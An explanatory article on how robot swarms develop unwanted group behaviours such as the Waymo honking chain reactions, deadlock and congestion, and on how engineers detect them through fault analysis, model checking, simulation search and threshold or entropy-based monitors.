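# Detecting and mitigating undesired emergent behaviours in robot swarms

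## What counts as an undesired emergent behaviour in a robot swarm?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, without a central controller. Each robot reacts to what it detects nearby, and these reactions together produce the group's behaviour. Engineers value this design because losing one robot rarely stops the rest, and the same program can run on ten robots or a thousand. However, the robots' reactions can also combine into group behaviour that nobody programmed. An undesired emergent behaviour is one of these unprogrammed group behaviours that harms people, the robots or the task, whether or not any robot is faulty.

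A recent example comes from San Francisco, where the driverless taxi company Waymo kept its cars between rides in a lot at 2nd and Harrison Streets, next to blocks of flats. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, the cars began honking at one another on 28 July 2024, often before dawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quoted Randol White, a neighbour who had welcomed the cars but now complained that there was nobody in them to talk to.

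The horns were working as designed. Waymo told Marcus (2024), in *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won't stop honking*, that it had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions by making a car honk if another car reversed too close to it. The feature worked on city streets. In a tight lot where many cars with the same feature were manoeuvring around each other, it set off what heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* described as chain reactions.

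Waymo took several attempts to fix the honking. In mid-August it changed the software to stop the cars honking in the lot. That night several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside it, got stuck behind each other and honked there, according to The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars. After a couple of quiet days, so many cars came back at once that a queue formed in the street, where the lot's restriction apparently did not apply. One car reversed, the car behind it honked and reversed too, and so on down the line. On 19 August a Waymo director, Vishay Nihalani, apologised on a livestream that a neighbour had set up to film the lot. Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, counted two software changes by then. Nihalani said the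 cars no longer honked when near each other, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*.

The honking of Waymo's taxis had the structure of swarm behaviour, because many identical cars followed the same local rule and the result appeared only when enough of them met. The fleet is not strictly a swarm, however, since Waymo's staff could close a street to all the cars at once.

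### How local rules make group patterns

Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023) studied a very simple swarm in *Indirect Swarm Control*. Every robot drives forward at a constant speed v, and its program only sets which way it turns. Its one sensor covers a cone in front of it and returns h = 1 if another robot is in the cone and h = 0 if not. The robot turns at rate +ω when h = 1 and at rate −ω when h = 0.

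No part of it mentions a circle, yet under the right conditions the robots settle into a rotating ring, which researchers call milling. Change the number of robots, their speed, their turning rate or the reach and width of the cone, and the same program can give a pulsating ring, a rough ellipse, a ring that keeps collapsing and re-forming, disorderly motion, or a swarm in pieces. For N robots with a cone of angle φ and range γ, Vega and colleagues give conditions under which a perfect ring, once formed, will last:

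φ = 2π/N and v/ω ≤ γ / (2 sin(π/N))

The inequality requires the robots to turn tightly enough. A constantly turning robot drives in a circle of radius v/ω, which must not exceed the radius of a ring of N robots spaced one sensing range apart. The equation makes the sensor's required cone angle depend on the number of robots, so six robots need a cone of 60 degrees and twelve need one of 30. If an operator doubled a well-behaved swarm of six without changing the sensors, the guarantee would no longer hold, even though the code was the same.

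Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, simulated 24 robots with a similar one-bit sensor. Each robot's program consisted of four numbers, which set the speeds of its left and right wheels when it detected another robot and when it did not. Some settings make the robots gather in a cluster (aggregation), others make them spread out (dispersal), and others make them circle. Some make them follow the walls of the arena, although their sensors cannot detect walls.

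Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, give exact tests for these patterns. For circling, they take the difference between the largest and smallest distances of robots from the group's centre and divide it by the smallest. Moving robots that score zero form a perfect ring. For aggregation, they compare the area of the robots' bodies with the area of the outline around the whole group. For dispersal, they measure how much the distance to the nearest neighbour varies between robots. Six evenly spaced robots moving round a circle pass the tests for both circling and dispersal.

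None of these patterns is good or bad in itself. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes foraging as a sequence in which a swarm may spread out to explore, gather where it finds something, travel home, form a trail and explore again. Clustering around the find is intended, but the same clustering at the nest exit causes a traffic jam.

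### Emergence depends on who is looking

An emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that arises from interactions and is not written into any one robot's program. Many authors add that it must surprise the observer, but definitions differ on this point. Vega and Nowzari argue that whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on the observer's vantage point and prior knowledge.

Vega and Nowzari's example is six equally spaced dots that move round a circle. If the dots are ducks on a merry-go-round, they are parts of one rigid object and there is no emergence. If they are separate objects that an outside force pushes round, Vega and Nowzari call the emergence "nominal", because no object responds to any other. If they are robots running the one-bit program above, feedback between them produces the ring, and the emergence is "weak", the kind usually associated with swarms. The recorded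 positions are the same in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires some knowledge of the mechanism. The example is therefore fairly convincing evidence against an older view that only the resolution and scope of the observation matter.

Vega and Nowzari acknowledge that tying emergence to surprise makes it a measure of ignorance, so a behaviour stops being emergent once somebody explains it. But a jam remains the same behaviour after an engineer understands it. Defining emergence by mechanism avoids this problem, and designers are well placed to apply that definition because they have the program. What they foresaw still matters a great deal, but it belongs to a separate distinction between known and unknown behaviours.

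### Three causes of bad group behaviour

A fault in one robot can sometimes affect others in the swarm. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots that collected resources for 15 minutes while 20, 40 or 60 per cent of them had sensor or motor faults. The swarms mostly coped, but faulty robots hindered healthy ones when space was constrained or when the robots had to maintain a chain of links to a fixed point. A few breakdowns helped, because robots that failed outside the corridors reduced the traffic inside them.

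A Byzantine robot is any robot that departs from its specification, through fault or malice, and may send false information. The term comes from a computer-science puzzle about generals who receive false messages. Such a robot harms the swarm through the information it sends, even if it drives normally. Suppose a swarm has to choose the better of two sites, with each robot sampling the sites and passing its opinion to its neighbours. A robot that keeps rating the worse site highly can change its neighbours' opinions, and they then pass the error on as their own. Byzantine behaviour overlaps with ordinary faults, since a robot that broadcasts readings from a broken sensor is an example of both.

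The remaining cause is healthy robots that interact badly, and it takes at least three forms: congestion, deadlock and fragmentation.

Congestion arises when too many robots share a space or a communication channel. In the simulations of *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), robots turn on the spot to avoid each other and sample their surroundings again only after they have moved on, so each avoidance manoeuvre, though correct, delays a measurement. Beyond a critical density, adding robots can make the group perform worse. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) distinguishes this movement congestion from communication congestion, in which conflicts between the opinions robots exchange hinder a decision.

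The decline can be abrupt. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated a warehouse where thousands of robots carry goods along rails, running the simulation 96 times at each arrival rate. At low rates, throughput rose in step with arrivals. From about 10,000 arrivals an hour, a few runs began to jam, and over a range of rates some runs kept maximum throughput while others with the same settings collapsed to almost nothing. Averaging the runs would show a gentle decline that hardly any single run followed. For some settings, one of their mathematical models has two stable states at the same swarm size, which would explain the split. They suspect that a busy system that is running well may be on "borrowed time" before it breaks down, though so far the evidence comes only from simulation and theory.

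Fragmentation is the splitting of a swarm into groups that have lost contact with each other. The one-bit program can produce it; in one simulation by Vega and colleagues, twelve robots ended up in four groups, one of them a single robot. They test for fragmentation by linking each pair of robots within sensing range of each other and computing the algebraic connectivity of the resulting network, which falls to zero when some robots have no path of links to others. The computation needs every robot's position, and a robot with a one-bit sensor cannot tell a small group from the whole swarm.

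### Two robots at a doorway

Deadlock is easiest to see with two robots. Suppose two identical robots approach a doorway from the left and the right at the same speed, and the doorway admits one robot at a time. Each follows a sensible rule that if another robot is about to cross its path, it stops until the path is clear. They arrive together, detect each other, and stop. Neither path will clear until the other robot moves, so both stay where they are.

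Robots A and B each pass every check they can run on themselves. Their motors respond, their batteries are charged, their sensor readings are accurate, they have hit nothing and kept their distance, and they applied the rule correctly by stopping. Yet neither gets through the door, and neither will any robot that queues behind them. A different rule, such as "back away for two seconds and try again", may not help, because identical robots back away together and return together.

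*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots move through tight shared spaces, explains how symmetry can cause deadlock or oscillation. When robots A and B meet at a doorway, "A first" and "B first" are equally good solutions, so the robots need something to break the tie. People break it when one of them slows down slightly. The survey measures the symmetry by the angle between the line joining the two robots and their relative velocity. The closer the angle is to zero, the more directly the robots are in conflict. The angle depends on both robots, so checking A's condition alone cannot reveal it.

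*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) defines deadlock partly by time: a robot short of its goal has had no movement command for longer than a threshold, typically a few seconds. Giving each robot a timer would help at this doorway, but a robot properly waiting its turn in a long queue would also set it off. Telling the two situations apart takes information about the other robots.

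### Known and unknown behaviours

The doorway jam is a known behaviour, meaning an undesired emergent behaviour that designers anticipated and described well enough to test for. Designers can also prepare a response to it, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first. An unknown behaviour is one that has no description or planned response.

Even very simple robots can behave in unexpected ways. When Mattson and Brown gave their simulated robots a second one-bit sensor, they found two patterns that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen in such robots. One of them, a closed loop with an inward dent, appeared once in 160 random samples and never in the results of their own search method. Both patterns were harmless, and the arena contained only the robots. *Designing robot swarms* (2024) points out that a deployed swarm will also meet people, animals and other machines in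 combinations that its designers cannot predict. It argues that the means to monitor, explain and verify the swarm's actions must develop alongside the swarm.

Dealing with either kind of behaviour, known or unknown, means measuring the swarm, deciding whether something is wrong, and responding. The monitor is the software, on the robots or outside them, that measures and decides. For a known behaviour, it can compare the measurements with a description and start the matching response. For an unknown one, it can at best detect that the swarm has departed from normal, so the response has to be general, such as falling back to a simple, previously tested behaviour or rolling back to an earlier recorded state. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for possible harms, makes unknown behaviours known before the swarm is deployed.

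Many behaviours are only partly expected, because designers may foresee the kind of behaviour but not its cause or scale. Waymo knew that its cars would honk at reversing cars, since that was the purpose of the feature, but by its own account it had not anticipated how often this would happen in its own lots. After the first repair, the honking came back in new circumstances, first in a cul-de-sac and then in a queue in the street. Designers can have a good test for a behaviour without having a response that fits it. Counting honks per hour would have detected all three episodes, but silencing the cars inside the lot dealt with only one of them.

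## Which bad collective behaviours can be found before deployment?

Engineers can find some undesired emergent behaviours before deployment, whereas Waymo dealt with the honking only after it had woken the neighbours. They can work through a swarm's possible faults on paper, check a mathematical model of the swarm exhaustively, search simulations for unfamiliar patterns, or give a simulated swarm awkward inputs until something goes wrong. They can then add any behaviour they find to the list of known behaviours, write a test for it and plan a response.

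### Working through the possible faults

Failure mode and effect analysis is a standard method in safety engineering. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, applied it to a swarm whose robots had to find and surround a beacon, much as marine robots might surround an oil spill.

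Radio contact held this swarm together. Each robot regularly broadcast its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot lost contact with a neighbour, it turned round to avoid leaving the swarm if few of its remaining neighbours were still in contact with the lost robot. A robot that sensed the beacon turned round whenever it lost contact with any neighbour, and this difference in behaviour slowly drew the whole swarm towards the beacon.

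Winfield and Nembrini judged what each of six faults would do to five group behaviours if it affected one robot or a few (under about 5 per cent of the swarm).

| Fault | Staying together | Keeping a radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | none | none | serious | serious | serious |
| Communications | minor | minor | minor | minor | minor |
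| Avoidance sensors | none | none | none | minor | minor |
| Beacon sensor | none | none | none | none | none |
| Control system (worst case) | minor | minor | serious | serious | serious |
| Everything at once | none | none | none | none | none |

The bottom row is counterintuitive because a robot that loses all power does less harm than one that loses only its motors. A robot without power drops out of the radio network, and the others steer round it as an obstacle. A robot that loses only its motors keeps broadcasting, so its neighbours still treat it as a member of the swarm and turn back when they lose contact with it. One stationary robot can therefore anchor the whole group. The control system row is deliberately cautious. Winfield and Nembrini thought that a robot with a broken controller would most likely drive straight on and get lost, but they allowed for one that stopped or spun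 on the spot.

They also estimated how the danger changes with the number of robots, N. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot's motors fail while its radio still works, and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. The swarm's reliability is then

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

The first term is the chance that no robot has become an anchor, and the second subtracts the chance that every robot is dead. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best swarm size is three or four robots. Beyond that, an extra robot is more likely to become an anchor than to be useful as a spare. The formula overstates the danger of anchors, because it counts a single one as fatal, and in some of Winfield and Nembrini's simulations the swarm pulled free. It also doesn't account for the fact that three robots may be too few to produce the behaviour at all. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "health warning" to the result, but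 it gave them a reason to examine partial failures more closely.

### Why larger swarms can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield confirmed the anchoring effect in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They ran ten e-pucks, which are small laboratory robots, towards a beacon. They made robots fail during a run and timed how long the rest took to get clear, with ten runs for each kind of failure. The robots used infrared signals instead of radio to stay together, and at least five had to be working for the group to move towards the beacon.

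Without hindrance, the swarm would have left a robot behind in 328 seconds on average. One dead robot raised the average to 387 seconds, and two raised it to 453. One robot with failed motors but working signals raised it to 879 seconds. With two such robots, the average was 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs. Times varied widely between runs, but on average the swarm took nearly twice as long to leave one partly failed robot behind as to leave two dead ones. Sometimes healthy robots also stayed behind, attracted by the failed robot's signals.

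Bjerknes and Winfield then asked what would happen in larger swarms. They used a standard reliability model in which a system of N components works as long as at least k of them do. If M is the average time before a robot fails, each robot is still working at time t with probability p = e^(−t/M), and the reliability of the swarm is

R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They set M at eight hours, a figure from other researchers' two-year record of 13 robots. For t they used the time that the swarm needs to escape a partly failed robot, since it may never get away if too many others fail in the meantime.

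The escape time, which is how long the swarm takes to travel half its own diameter, is proportional to the number of robots, N, because this swarm's diameter is proportional to √N and its speed to 1/√N. The trials with ten robots gave 87.9 seconds per robot. From the same trials, Bjerknes and Winfield also assumed that the swarm can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed.

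For 40 robots, the escape takes 40 × 87.9 seconds, or nearly an hour. Between four and five robots will fail in that time on average, and the swarm can tolerate only four failures. Its reliability is about 0.5, compared with about 0.97 for ten robots by the same calculation. The number of robots expected to fail during one escape grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, but the number it can lose grows only in proportion to its size. If each robot lasted 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would have 70 robots instead of 20.

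I would not rely on the figure of 40.

The escape time and the one-tenth allowance both come from trials with ten robots. The model also treats every failure as the anchoring kind, although some robots would fail completely. The squared growth is more general, since it applies to any swarm whose escape time increases with its size. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms will need robots that actively detect and isolate their failed neighbours.

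### Checking every state of a model

Trials and simulations show what happens in particular runs, while model checking covers every possible run of a simplified model. An engineer describes the robots as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, then writes the property to be checked in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A program explores every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of moves that violates it.

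Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked the alpha algorithm, a simpler relative of the radio rule above. A robot drives forward until the number of robots in range falls below a threshold α, and then turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction. The property they wanted for each robot i was

□◇ connectedᵢ

The box means "always" and the diamond means "at some time in the future". Together they require that whenever robot i loses contact with the others, it eventually reconnects.

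Dixon and colleagues kept the model finite by putting the robots on a small grid whose opposite edges join up, starting with a five-by-five grid. Each robot faces one of four directions and detects others in the eight squares around it, and α is 1. When all the robots moved at the same time, two robots always found each other again, but three did not always do so.

In the counterexample for three robots, robots 1 and 2 drive north together while robot 3, beside them, drives south. After one step robot 3 is out of range, so it turns round and follows them. All three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind forever. Robots 1 and 2 never turn back, because each still has one neighbour and the rule requires only one. Neither doubling the radio range nor raising α to 2 fixed the problem. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failure in a separate simulation.

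Julien Nembrini, who designed the alpha algorithm, had already described this flaw and corrected it in a later version. The study is therefore good evidence that model checking can find a real design flaw from the rules alone, but it did not find a previously unknown behaviour.

The answer also depended on how the model handled time. When the robots took turns to move, even two could lose each other permanently. The same happened when the model allowed them to run at different speeds, since one robot could then take hundreds of steps before the other moved. Dixon and colleagues dismissed these counterexamples because the real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per step. This seems reasonable, but people making such judgements could mistakenly dismiss a genuine failure.

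The main obstacle is the number of states. On an n × n grid, each robot has n² positions, four directions and two modes of motion, so r robots have (8n²)^r combinations. On the smallest grid, five by five, two robots have 40,000 combinations and three have 8 million. On an eight-by-eight grid, with extra variables to record whose turn it is, three robots have 2.8 billion. Some of the three-robot checks took several hours. By the same formula, ten robots on the smallest grid would have about 10²³ combinations.

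*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emerging Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) records positions relative to a reference instead of as fixed squares, so the model checker does not check the same arrangement again in every part of the grid. This cut the number of states by a factor of about 100, but each additional robot multiplies that number by 200 even on the smallest grid, so the reduction is too small to offset adding one robot.

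Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for swarms of every size at once. Researchers usually look for a cutoff, a number of robots such that if the property holds for swarms up to that size, it holds for all larger ones. An ordinary model checker can then check the swarms up to that size. No general procedure works for every system, so researchers look for conditions on how the robots interact that guarantee a cutoff, and they have applied this approach to the alpha algorithm. The cutoff has to be proved, because an engineer who checked only two robots and assumed larger swarms were safe would have approved an algorithm that fails with three.

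### Searching for patterns

A model checker can only check a property that someone has specified, but evolutionary search can find patterns that nobody has described. Mattson and Brown found two new patterns this way in their simulated robots.

They first simulated 10,000 randomly chosen programs and turned the robots' final movements in each run into a small grey picture. A neural network learned to convert each picture into five numbers, so that similar patterns received similar numbers. A person then labelled a small share of the pictures, which corrected the network where its idea of similarity differed from a human's. The search bred new programs from old ones over 100 generations, favouring those whose patterns were unlike anything seen before. It scored a pattern b by its average distance from the k most similar patterns in the archive, a₁ to aₖ:

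novelty(b) = (1/k) Σ dist(b, aᵢ)

Finally, the program grouped the archive into clusters and showed the person one example of each. For robots with one sensor, the search found all six patterns that researchers already knew. For robots with two sensors, it found 6.1 distinct patterns on average, compared with 5.1 for an earlier method that used measurements chosen by experts. One of the new patterns was a ring of robots circling a smaller ring.

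Simulated robots can do things that real ones cannot, and this difference between simulated and physical behaviour is known as the reality gap. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* by testing patterns found in simulation on eight real robots costing about $80 each. Before searching, they adjusted the simulator to match the robots' measured friction and limited the speeds to those at which the sensors worked reliably. Of the 30 programs that produced a recognisable pattern in this simulator, 20 worked on the real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. With a mostly unadjusted simulator, only 5 of 18 worked within three attempts.

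The unadjusted simulator also produced two patterns that never appeared on the real robots. In one, robots slid along the walls, which friction prevented in reality. In the other, they circled in a loose group and often collided head-on, but real robots could not slip past each other as the simulated ones did. A designer who trusted that simulator would have wrongly listed both behaviours as possible. Missing a behaviour that does occur on real robots is more worrying for safety, and these trials could not reveal such omissions because they started from behaviours found in simulation.

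*Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (Vega, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a bad collective behaviour found in an experiment with physical robots. The robots were TurboPis, small wheeled robots with cameras, running the one-bit circling program described earlier. A faulty robot repeatedly failed to detect the robot in front of it and drifted inwards, and the circle broke apart and had to form again. In Winfield and Nembrini's swarm, by contrast, a robot cut off from its neighbours wandered off and did little harm. The effect of a fault depends on the rules that the other robots follow, so designers cannot reuse one swarm's failure table for another.

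The accident led Vega and colleagues back to the simulator to test how one robot with a different program could affect the swarm. The program made the robot stop and spin quickly whenever it detected no other robots. It moved to the middle of the ring, and the swarm formed a bull's-eye. The researchers wrote that they would have missed this pattern without the physical trials.

Researchers ran 56 simulations in a deliberately crude simulator to map which speeds and turning rates would produce a circle, a stretched ring, colliding clusters or separate groups. They then tested nine settings on the robots, and five matched the map. This level of agreement makes the map useful for choosing the next experiment, but it is too weak to justify calling an untested setting safe.

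### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing comes from software security, where testers automatically feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. A tester could apply it to a simulated group of drones flying past an obstacle. The tester would falsify one drone's satellite position and look for cases in which a different drone hits the obstacle because it reacted to its misled neighbour. The drone that crashed would have accurate position data, so checking its own sensors would reveal no fault.

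The tester could work out which drones influence each other most and then adjust the false position step by step to bring the drones closer to a collision, instead of trying false positions at random. Repeating the test with more drones would be worthwhile, because a single misled drone might mislead more neighbours in a larger swarm.

### What each method cannot find

Failure analysis starts from faults, so a table like Winfield and Nembrini's leaves out problems that arise without one, such as two healthy robots stopping at a doorway. Their analysis also covered only faults inside the robots, one kind at a time. They noted that even within these limits, engineers have to brainstorm hazards because no formal method exists for listing them.

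Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, recommend a broader ethical risk assessment, in which designers and outside stakeholders consider what could go wrong with a single robot and, separately, with the whole swarm. They also consider whether the emergent behaviour itself could physically harm people, animals or the environment, so the assessment includes harm that occurs without a fault. Winfield and colleagues describe the process as subjective and accept that it may not expose every risk.

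Model checking can miss a failure when the property it checks is slightly wrong. Dixon and colleagues point out that in a swarm of four or more, their property would still hold if the robots split into separate groups, because every robot would still have a neighbour. The split swarm would pass the check even if the designer wanted the robots to stay together. A stricter property would catch the split, but the designer would have to think of fragmentation to write it. Model checking also cannot find a failure caused by anything missing from the model, such as a slippery floor.

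Searches based on pictures of movement cannot distinguish patterns that look alike but differ in radio traffic, so they would miss communication congestion. Their users also look for interesting patterns, which are not always the harmful ones. Mattson and colleagues classed half of the 60 programs their searches returned as "random" and did not try them on the robots. They describe this category as including robots that crash into walls or do not move, which a safety engineer would want to examine first. These searches also vary the robots' program and keep the arena the same, whereas a designer with a finished program needs to vary the surroundings.

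Fuzz testing keeps the program fixed, but it needs a definition of failure. If the test checks only for collisions, a swarm that avoids every obstacle but never reaches its destination will pass. Fuzz testing also varies only the inputs the testers chose.

Field experience could fill some of these gaps, as it did for Waymo, but there is little so far. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercially deployed robot swarm when they wrote, so designers have almost no accident reports to draw on.

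## How can a swarm detect a behaviour it was told to look for?

To detect a known behaviour, the monitor needs a measurable sign of it. The simplest detector is a threshold trigger, which starts a response when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. In Waymo's lot, for example, an alarm could have gone off above a certain number of honks per hour. The comparison is trivial, but designers have to decide what to measure, who adds up the measurements, and how far the limit should be from normal operation.

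### From measurement to alarm

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, wrote a set of numerical limits for a swarm that runs the cloakroom at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The robots collect jackets in small boxes, store them and bring them back. One hazard is that robots will block a critical path, and several of the limits concern robots that stop moving:

- Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds.
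- Every robot outside the delivery site must move at least once every 100 seconds.
- If half the robots each lose half their wheel motors, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10 per cent. The same limit applies if a tenth of the robots lose all communication.

Another requirement is the same as the 10 per cent rule, except that its limit is 20 per cent. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan separately for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case, and the looser limit appears to apply to the worst case.

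A monitor could turn the 10 per cent rule into an alarm. Each robot times how long it has stayed in one place and raises a flag if it has been there for more than 10 seconds, unless it is in the delivery site. The monitor raises the alarm when at least 10 per cent of the robots have raised a flag. Robots in the delivery site don't raise flags because they have to stop there to hand over jackets, and a busy evening would otherwise look like a jam.

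In the cloakroom design, robots can exchange data only within 5 metres of each other and must be equally close to an operator's terminal to report to it, so no robot in a large hall can directly count the flags across the whole swarm. *AERoS* used a simulated copy of a laboratory measuring 4 metres by 4, where the longest possible distance is 5.7 metres and almost every robot is in range of every other. A larger site would need some way to pass the counts along.

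Monitors can be arranged in a hierarchy. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) places them on each robot in a surveillance and reconnaissance swarm, on a coordinator for each squad of nearby robots, and at a node that covers the whole swarm. It distinguishes properties of one robot's record from properties of several robots' combined records. Each robot can check the 100-second rule using its own record, but checking the 10 per cent rule requires the combined records.

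Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the limits by considering the hazards, the measurements available to assess them, and what was realistic for robots of that specification. They give no calculation for choosing 10 per cent over 8 or 15. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in the simulated laboratory. They also suggest using monitors during verification to record how long robots stay in a stationary state, but leave a worked example of the whole process to future work. A monitor could use these requirements to raise an alarm, but nobody has yet tested them that way, so there are no figures for how many real blockages the alarm would catch or how often it would go off without one.

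The choice of measurement also determines which failures the alarm will miss. A robot that shuffles back and forth in a doorway keeps resetting its timer, and a Byzantine robot that knew the time limit could do the same. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes a non-malicious version of this problem. In its simpler simulations, robots were in avoidance states more often than in states that advanced their task. This could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress. Detecting livelock would require a measure of progress, such as deliveries per minute.

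### How often fifty healthy robots would raise the alarm

A false alarm is a detection raised when nothing is wrong. Suppose 50 robots work in the cloakroom, and each is stationary outside the delivery site 4 per cent of the time for innocent reasons, such as waiting for a guest to pass. On average two robots are stationary. Since the rule requires fewer than 10 per cent, five stationary robots are enough to break it. If the robots stop independently, the probability that exactly k of them are stationary is

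P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96^(50−k)

The probabilities that exactly zero, one, two, three or four healthy robots are stationary at once are about 13, 27, 28, 18 and 9 per cent. They add up to 95 per cent, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of five or more. A monitor that checked every 10 seconds and raised an alarm at five or more would make 360 checks an hour and raise about 18 false alarms.

The designer could require three alarms in a row before the swarm responds. If the checks are independent, the probability of a false alarm falls to 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, which is roughly one false alarm every 22 hours. But the swarm would then detect a large jam 30 to 40 seconds after the robots stop, instead of 10 to 20 seconds with a single check, depending on when the next check falls.

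Requiring three alarms in a row delays detection more for small jams. If three robots are stuck in a doorway, the count reaches five only when at least two of the other 47 are also stationary, which happens in about 57 per cent of checks. A single-check alarm would go off within two checks on average, but three alarms in a row would take about ten checks, or 100 seconds. By then the separate 100-second rule, which can detect even one stuck robot, would have caught them, so the two rules work well together.

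Raising the limit to 20 per cent is another way to reduce false alarms. Ten or more healthy robots would be stationary in only about 1 check in 40,000, and a very large jam would still set off the alarm at the first check. However, the alarm would almost never detect a jam of five robots.

The same percentage limit also has different effects in swarms of different sizes. In a swarm of ten, one stationary robot is already 10 per cent of the swarm, so healthy robots would break the rule in about a third of checks. In a swarm of 500, they would almost never break it by chance, but a jam of 20 robots could easily go unnoticed. A designer who changes the number of robots should recalculate the limit.

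Other detectors also commonly wait for more evidence. The fault detector in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) collects a set number of data points before each decision. It also enforces a minimum time between changes of decision, so that a robot does not switch rapidly between its usual data source and a backup.

### Why real stoppages spoil the calculation

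The figures of 5 per cent and 1 in 8,000 both depend on independence, which is unrealistic in a cloakroom because a guest who stands in an aisle stops the nearest robot and the robots behind it.

Suppose the 50 robots travel in ten groups of five, and all the robots in a group stop together. Each group is stationary 4 per cent of the time, so each robot is stationary as often as before. One stopped group is now enough to break the rule, and the probability that at least one group has stopped is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 per cent. There are about seven times as many false alarms as before.

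Stoppages are also correlated over time. If the guest stands in the aisle for a minute, the same five robots will break the rule at about five checks in a row. An alarm at one check makes an alarm at the next very likely, so requiring three alarms in a row removes few false alarms other than those caused by brief stops.

A designer can record the swarm during normal operation and count how often three consecutive checks break the rule, instead of multiplying probabilities. The recording should come from the real site if possible. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, a robot's probability of entering the restricted zones in a fire-exit scenario differed between a detailed simulation and the real robots. A limit that gives one false alarm a day in simulation may give many more in the building, or so few alarms that it misses real jams.

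The percentage of stationary robots also does not show where they are. Five robots that have stopped in five different aisles probably need no response, whereas five in one doorway may block it. The monitor has to measure how the robots are arranged to tell these cases apart.

### Measuring order with entropy

The field of organic computing tries to give technical systems lifelike abilities, such as organising and repairing themselves. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) proposes a design that lets a system organise itself but can still react to unexpected group behaviour. An observer measures the system, and a controller decides whether to intervene. *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) describes the design's parts in detail.

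The observer samples and logs raw data, such as each robot's position. It then calculates derived quantities, such as speed from successive positions, and reduces the data to a few numbers that describe the whole group. It may also predict how those numbers will change. The controller compares the numbers with its rules and picks an action. It can change the robots' rules, the network through which they interact, or their surroundings. If someone switches off the observer and controller, the robots keep working.

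The group-level numbers come from a measure that Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006) introduced in *Quantitative Emergence*. They define emergence as the formation of order from disorder through self-organisation, and they measure disorder by entropy, a quantity from information theory. The designer chooses an attribute, such as heading, and divides it into a fixed number of possible values. If pⱼ is the share of robots that have value j, the entropy H and the relative emergence e are

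H = Σ pⱼ log₂(1/pⱼ)

e = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

Hmax is the entropy when every value is equally common. Suppose eight robots can each face north, east, south or west. If two face each direction, H is 2 bits, which is the maximum, so e = 0. If all eight face north, H = 0 and e = 1. If six face north and two face east, H is 0.81 bits and e is 0.59. A threshold trigger can use e the same way it would use a percentage of stationary robots.

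Entropy depends on which attribute is measured. In Richter's example, nine balls sit in a neat formation, five of one colour and four of another. Their positions are orderly, but the entropy of their colours is 0.991 bits out of a possible 1. Entropy also does not distinguish good order from bad, so the designer has to know which attribute reveals the unwanted behaviour.

Richter tested the design on simulated chickens instead of robots. Caged hens sometimes crowd round a wounded bird and peck it to death. In the simulation, 40 chickens moved on a 30-by-30 grid. Each followed simple local rules, such as moving towards a wounded chicken or a chicken already following one. Clusters formed and moved around until the wounded bird died. The observer calculated e for the chickens' horizontal positions, vertical positions and headings at every step. When the values crossed set limits, the controller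 made a noise at the centre of the flock to scatter it.

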